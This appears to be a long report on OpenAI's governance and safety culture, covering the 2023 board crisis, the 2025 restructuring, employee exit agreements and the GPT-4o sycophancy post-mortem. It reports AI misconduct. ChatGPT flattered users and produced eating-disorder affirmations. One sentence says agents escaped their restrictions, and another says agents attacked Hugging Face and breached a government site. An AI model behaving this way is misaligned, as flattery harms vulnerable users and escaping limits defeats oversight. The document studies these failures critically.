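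Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. When the directors appointed someone else, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter calling on the directors to resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, if they didn't. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

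By late Tuesday the two sides had agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

Employees had a lot of money at stake that week. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. A researcher who had expected to sell $2 million of shares could lose nearly all of it if the company fell apart. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs with matching pay. Employees therefore risked very little by signing the letter, and may have risked more by refusing when nearly all of their colleagues signed.

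Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, held a licence to its technology and was now offering to hire its workforce. The directors could have refused to resign, and the charity would still have owned the company, but the company might have had few employees and little computing power.

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the directors caused their own defeat. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had hurried, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.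 According to the summary, the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

OpenAI didn't publish the full findings of WilmerHale's inquiry. The directors who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and they decided what outsiders would see. The review therefore wasn't independent, though WilmerHale may have done careful work.

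The directors' reasons came out slowly. Toner told a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever acknowledged writing a long memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness at a 2026 trial, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. These accounts all come from one side of the dispute. Taylor replied to Toner that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter, and he cited the law firm's conclusions.

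Toner also said that the directors kept their plan secret because they thought Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. That was a good reason to say nothing before the vote, but a poor one for giving no examples afterwards. If the board had published two of its examples on the Friday evening, employees would at least have had something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

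Others think the board was overpowered. On this view, a better statement would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's offer, so the staff would have signed the letter anyway. Sutskever's behaviour supports this. He had written the case against Altman, so he didn't need the board to explain it, yet he signed when the company seemed about to collapse. But this is limited evidence, because he was only one person and had close friends on the other side.

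Both explanations are probably right. The directors could have resisted the investors only by keeping a good part of the staff, and they wasted that chance within hours. But even if they had explained themselves persuasively, they would have been asking several hundred people to risk a great deal of money for a principle.

The episode also weakened support for the structure. Altman's removal and return "kicked off the company's effort to restructure", according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

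### What happened to the safety teams

On 5 July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models.

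The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20, and OpenAI would still have kept its word if it later had 1,000 units and the team's 20 were only 2% of the total. It was also unclear how much the team should get in any one year. Even so, six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune in 2024 that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

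Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At the time, departing staff who criticised the company still risked losing their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members among other research groups, describing this as a way to integrate their work more deeply.

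Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. He had evidently been able to tell them so, and they had decided otherwise. His case is therefore weak evidence of suppressed dissent but fairly strong evidence of mission drift, because by these accounts OpenAI was failing to keep the pledge and never withdrew it. OpenAI could have shown whether it was keeping the pledge by publishing how much computing power the team used.

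Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, which was separate from Superalignment, in September 2024. Under Joshua Achiam, it was to work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for the mission. Much of its work was explaining the mission to employees and the public. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and moved its six or seven members to other work. Achiam became chief futurist, studying how the world will change in response to AI. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, which is believable on the public evidence. But it was the third such group disbanded in 21 months, after Superalignment and the AGI Readiness team, and employees worried about the company's direction now have fewer colleagues whose job is to listen to them.

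### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's leaders wanted to raise money without capping investors' returns. Their first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. It attributed the decision to discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders, while the Delaware Department of Justice said the decision resulted from "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general.

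The final version of the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft got 27%, worth around $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so.

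| | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | No investors | At most 100 times the stake in the first round | No cap |
| What the nonprofit gets | Donations | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and possibly more after 15 years |
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | A company board that the nonprofit appoints |

The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received a large holding it can use now. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor had said the stake would make it one of the best-funded philanthropic organisations in the world. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If it is merely a very successful company, the shares are probably worth more than the old claim. The nonprofit loses most if OpenAI becomes extremely rich, which is the case the founders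 designed the cap for. The shares also give the Foundation, which is meant to restrain the business, the same interest in a high valuation as other shareholders.

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, called Class N. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The company can't change its mission, sell itself or create other voting rights over the board without the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum doesn't give him an express veto, so he might have to go to court to stop it. The Foundation's board may also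 decide to give up its Class N stock.

Much therefore depends on who sits on that board. The attorneys general required only two Foundation directors who don't also serve on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became the second on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics a year after the agreement, noted that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

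Directors with two roles must take yearly training on where their duties lie, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This shows how much the Foundation relies on the business it supervises, though it isn't sinister.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of November 2023 complicate this claim, because the nonprofit's board did try to impose its will then, although the directors and their critics disagree about whether it acted on its values or on a grievance. The attempt failed, which supports Weissman's conclusion that the control was illusory more than it supports his reason for it.

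### A committee that can stop a release

The strongest new safeguard requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed this as "a critical foundational requirement". However, OpenAI's managers will have reasons to define safety and security narrowly. If a decision about advertising or prices is not classed as a safety issue, directors may weigh users' welfare against profit, even when the decision affects users substantially.

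The rule expressly covers all decisions by the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, eleven days after Leike's public criticism. Altman was a member from the start until that September, when the board made it an independent oversight body. Under the agreements with the two states, the committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the launch. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all of its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

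This power is easier to use than the one the board tried to use in 2023. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's shares at once, whereas delaying a model for six weeks costs money but is unlikely to make 700 people resign. However, more money is now at stake. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in 2026, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

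The committee also needs to know what to stop. It depends on OpenAI's staff for evidence, just as NASA's reviewers depended on the shuttle teams, and the company may play down problems in its summaries. Kolter's access to board papers helps only if those papers include the problems. Having Christiano on the committee may help more, since he can probably judge technical claims himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

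The committee is hard to judge that way because the California memorandum doesn't require it to publish its decisions or any disagreement among its members. The memorandum does require the company to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and senior staff to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions in a run of incidents in 2026, and that Kolter had made no public comment by the time Christiano joined.

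### Musk v. OpenAI, and who may enforce a mission

Musk, who had helped fund the nonprofit, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its purpose. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the 2025 restructuring and award damages that news reports put as high as $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk, who had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, was trying to sabotage a competitor. Its lawyers also presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm to raise enough money.

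On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) noted that an antitrust question remained open.

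OpenAI won, but the court didn't decide whether it had kept to its mission. Musk had argued that he could not have sued earlier because suspecting a future theft is different from suffering one. The jury rejected this argument on the facts of his case, but gradual change does make it hard to know when to sue. A donor who sues at the first small step has little evidence, but waiting until the change is unmistakable may mean missing a deadline that ran from an earlier step.

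Enforcement then falls mainly to the attorneys general. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegations have not been tested in court. Bonta brought the case under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable mission.

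### Drift or adaptation?

OpenAI made most of the changes to its legal structure in the open, which is a reason not to call them drift. It announced the for-profit arm and the cap in 2019, and Musk also seems to have recognised that it needed capital. It proposed the recapitalisation publicly and gave up part of it when two states objected. People may reasonably think the result is a bad deal for humanity, but they were able to argue against it before it happened. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its written pledge to pause development also raises the question of whether the change counts as drift.

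The case for drift rests on smaller matters, such as the computing power that Superalignment reportedly never received and a change in OpenAI's tax filings. Earlier filings described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the filing for 2024 omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The change may mean little, because the mission in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stayed the same and the attorneys general have now bound the company to it.

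That mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is too broad to settle many arguments. An executive can defend either raising money faster or slowing down as a way to serve it. Drift from a promise is much easier to detect when the promise specifies an amount or a power, such as a fifth of the computing or a committee's authority to stop a launch.

The most useful evidence would come from decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted. At least one favours OpenAI. In autumn 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* discusses. The company gave up revenue by doing so, and a business that had wholly abandoned its purpose might have released the model anyway. But a company also has commercial reasons to withhold a model that could embarrass it, particularly before a sale of shares. The committee's minutes would show whether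 its members had to insist on withholding the model, or whether managers had already decided to do so when they asked for approval.

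## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Leike's public criticism of OpenAI in May 2024 was unusual. Most people who had left the company said almost nothing about it, partly because OpenAI had for years asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

### What departing staff had to sign

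OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, a kind of share that vested, or became theirs, as they worked. At most technology companies, employees who leave keep their vested shares. OpenAI's grant terms required departing employees to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, so a recruit who read those terms would have had little reason to expect the release to contain anything else.

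The document she received when she left went much further. In one version of its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) asked the employee to give up existing legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. She also promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone else in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The clause also protected the company's directors, officers and shareholders, had no end date and made no exception for true statements. Her only benefit in return was keeping her vested units.

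She also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them repeated the terms. If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal costs. The secrecy made the rest of the contract more effective, since people considering a job at OpenAI couldn't hear about the terms from those who had left.

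The offer lapsed after seven days, even though the grant terms allowed 60. Vox reported that one employee who asked for another week to review the papers was told the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. In its next set of papers, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which shareholders in a private company can sell their shares for cash. Shares he could never sell would be worth very little to him, yet OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not taken them away.

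### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary from June 2024, he recalled that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear he would lose his vested shares after 60 days if he didn't sign the exit agreement. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his refusal.

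Press reports valued the shares at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo found them hard to value, but thought they had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family's net worth without them was at most about $350,000.

He gave up this money for a fairly narrow freedom. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could give his opinions and discuss public facts but couldn't reveal what he had learned at work. He also had to decide before he knew what he might want to say. An employee with a specific warning can weigh it against the likely consequences of speaking. People leaving OpenAI had about a week to decide whether being free to criticize the company for the rest of their lives was worth more to them than the money, and most signed.

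Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost the shares. The first press report said he had to surrender them, but OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented him without charge, later wrote that OpenAI had restored his equity. The dates help reconcile these accounts. A sixty-day deadline counted from any day in April would have fallen between 31 May and 29 June, and OpenAI changed its policy before then. Kokotajlo believed he had given up the shares, but the deadline had probably not passed when the policy changed.

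### Exposure and reversal

Kelsey Piper disclosed the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

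The next day Altman apologised on Twitter. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said that OpenAI had never used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the letter telling employees about the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers repeated the 60-day condition and allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

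OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

Kwon admitted to staff that the provision had existed since 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for the delay. OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. But it denied ever taking anyone's shares, and Altman denied knowing about the provision.

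Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows that he approved the papers but doesn't prove that he read them, and chief executives sign a lot of documents prepared by lawyers, so his denial could be true. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon apologised without directly answering. The timing Kwon admitted to is harder to excuse than Altman's signature. If the team found the problem in April, OpenAI had several weeks to tell former employees that their shares were safe, and it told them only after a journalist had published the story.

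### How free the former employees were

In some e-mails to former staff, OpenAI released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause, but in others it said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. Beth Barnes, a former employee who led the testing nonprofit METR, pointed out that the contract's terms allowed changes only through a document signed by both parties, whereas she had received an e-mail. Another former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, hesitated to announce his release because he thought he was still forbidden to mention the agreement. He asked OpenAI for permission and received it.

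This made it hard for outsiders to tell who could speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited former employees to state publicly that they were free of the clause, so that others' silence would be more noticeable. The post listed at least 12 former employees who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations. A commenter who had been under an agreement replied that people in such jobs avoid attacking particular companies anyway. That is plausible, but the public couldn't tell whether former employees were silent out of professional restraint or because of an undisclosed contractual duty.

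Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her they were released, and she had heard from nobody still under the clause, apart from people with mutual agreements such as Sutskever. Her evidence is fairly good, though people afraid to speak would have been less likely to contact a reporter.

The clause may not have been the main reason for silence. Barnes said the risk of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable criticism. She thought confidentiality agreements mattered more, along with the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. OpenAI's exit papers support her point about confidentiality. They defined confidential information to include the company's policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies",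 and dropping the ban on disparagement did not narrow that definition.

### The four principles

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo. The other six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests that those four expected some punishment even though the company had apologised less than three weeks earlier. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

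The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
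4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The right-to-warn letter argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. For example, a company might publicly promise to spend six weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities and then spend one. In 2024 this would often have been legal, so an employee who reported it might have had no legal protection. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, said that if OpenAI broke the commitments in its safety framework, an employee could turn only to the company itself.

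Reporting to the board could be risky too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he gave the directors a memo about poor security and received a formal warning for it. By his account, the company later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information, and it has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

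### Could the letter license leaks?

Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, agreed that some whistleblower protection must exist but called the letter a serious error. He thought the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgment, which could be dangerous in itself. A description of how a company achieved a new ability, for example, could help a competitor or a hostile government. He would have preferred a letter limited to discussing risk without confidential material.

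Achiam also worried about trust. He said AI companies had let their staff talk openly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that staff would keep secrets. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to go public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, citing her own experience. Her colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But Askell was describing objections she made inside the company, so her example doesn't fully address his worry about leaks.

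The signers partly answered this objection in the letter itself. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that the aim was to get companies to create such a process. A company that feared leaks could make them much less likely by giving its staff another way to raise concerns.

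This answers the charge of carte blanche, but it leaves open who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed. A researcher who has simply lost an argument may conclude that the process failed, while a company will rarely find fault with its own process. An outside body that could receive secrets in confidence would avoid much of this problem, so the second principle is probably more important than the fourth.

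### Anthropic's severance terms

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign the letter by name. He said he had no particular criticism of how his present or former employers treated whistleblowers. He soon disclosed that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement when he left one of those former employers, Anthropic, in 2022. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that Anthropic had paid him cash for signing and had not threatened any earlier pay. He had no equity, and the company released him from the agreement when he asked. His remark about Anthropic may have been sincere, but readers in June didn't know that a contract barred him from criticising the company.

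Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. People who had signed them could now say so, but Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements. He also said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity.

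A departing Anthropic employee who refused to sign gave up severance pay, whereas one at OpenAI stood to lose what she had already earned. McCandlish called the cases narrow, but Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that a clause included by default in severance agreements sounded like the opposite. Both descriptions could be accurate if few departing employees received severance. Anthropic began its review only after the OpenAI scandal, and told the public about its own agreements after outsiders had started asking.

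### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements broke the law. The SEC enforces the laws that protect investors, and its rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to it. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers asked the commissioners to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to correct them.

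The 2024 exit papers expressly allowed former employees to give information to government agencies, so they do not support the simplest version of this allegation. But they required signers to waive any money recovered through an agency's action on their behalf. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and it's unclear whether the waiver covered those awards. A signer who received an official order to disclose something also had to notify OpenAI's human resources department. Someone with seven days to read the contract could easily have concluded that it was safer not to contact a regulator.

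Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). "All" was an overstatement, because OpenAI had made an exception for mutual agreements in May. No public SEC finding has settled whether the old terms were illegal.

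### What companies adopted

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted most of the first principle through changes they made in 2024. OpenAI's share sales at first fell short of it. In at least two of them, former employees could sell at most $2 million of shares while current employees could sell $10 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. Later in June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had reversed this policy and would give both groups the same limit.

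Companies partly adopted the second and third principles. OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline when the letter appeared, as The Decoder noted, and Anthropic had one for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Both have since published fuller policies on raising concerns. But the signers wanted anonymity that staff could verify and a route to an independent organisation, and a company hotline provides neither. OpenAI's assurance about government agencies covers only some of the audiences in the third principle and does not extend to the public.

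No major AI company appears to have adopted the letter's fourth principle. An employee who takes confidential information about a risk to the press can still expect to be fired and perhaps sued, unless a statute passed since 2024 protects her.

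## OpenAI's public corrections: the GPT-4o update and the Medicare breach

In May 2024, OpenAI apologised for its exit agreements but never fully explained how the fault had lasted five years. A good public correction admits the fault and explains its cause, so that outsiders can judge whether it is likely to happen again.

OpenAI came fairly close to this in May 2025, a week after it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It did much worse in 2026, when one of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI knew about the breach for about four weeks before it told the agency that ran the site.

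### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI put a model called GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The update of April 2025 made it sycophantic. As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains the term, a sycophantic model gives answers that exploit quirks in the people who rate them, instead of better answers. It may praise a foolish business plan or agree with a delusion. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

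*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, describes how the company trains the model. The model writes answers to a prompt, and a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving fresher data and memory, which retains details from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

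Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w in the total and quality has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when 0.6w is more than 0.2, which means when approval has more than one third of the weight.

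| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A fairly small change in the weight reverses the result, and nobody at the company has to want flattery for this to happen. The example also shows how two harmless changes can do damage together. At a weight of 0.3 the candid answer still wins. But suppose memory lets the model fit its praise to the person, so that the approval score for flattery rises from 0.9 to 1. The flattering answer now totals 0.72 and beats the candid one at 0.71. An engineer who tested the approval signal without the memory feature would have seen no problem. (OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.)

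### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI staff tested the model on stored sets of questions, a process the company calls offline evaluation, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much the same thing as the signal OpenAI had just added to the training. In the invented example, a trial that recorded only approval would score flattery at 0.9 and candour at 0.5, so OpenAI would mistake the fault for a success.

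OpenAI also had expert testers talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process tested for neither. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

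OpenAI had to choose between good figures and a few people's unease. It launched the GPT-4o update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". NASA's managers made a similar choice before the Challenger launch.

By OpenAI's account, releasing the update was a bad decision but not suppressed dissent, since the people in charge heard the testers and had a reason for overruling them. But in November 2025 the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version was too eager to validate users. If so, OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy is true only in a narrow sense, and the post-mortem understated what staff knew. A written objection from before the launch would show which account is right.

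### From release to explanation

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

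The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, and Willison (2025) was delighted with it, comparing it to the reports that good engineering teams write after a system failure. The longer account is much more useful because, besides explaining the technical fault, it revealed that OpenAI had received a warning and given it too little weight when deciding to release the update.

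### Lawsuits, distress and the end of GPT-4o

Withdrawing the update didn't resolve concerns about harm, because OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm. The plaintiffs in those seven cases allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

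The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week in 2024 to launch the model ahead of Google. The Washington Post had reported similar claims from employees in July 2024. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In the Raine case, it denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed the Raines' son more than 100 times to seek help.

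The post-mortem resolves few of these allegations and denials. It shows that by 2 May 2025 OpenAI recognised flattery as a possible danger to mental health. It cannot show that flattery caused a particular death, and it does not cover how long the company tested the original model a year earlier.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of distress among its users. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and the figures date from after the April update, so they can't show whether the update made distress more common or more severe. Even so, OpenAI had no obligation to publish them, and nobody outside the company could have produced them.

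OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because many of them complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The complaints were sincere, and some people had probably benefited from the model. But they show why user approval is a poor measure of safety, because people who depend on a flattering chatbot will object when it disappears.
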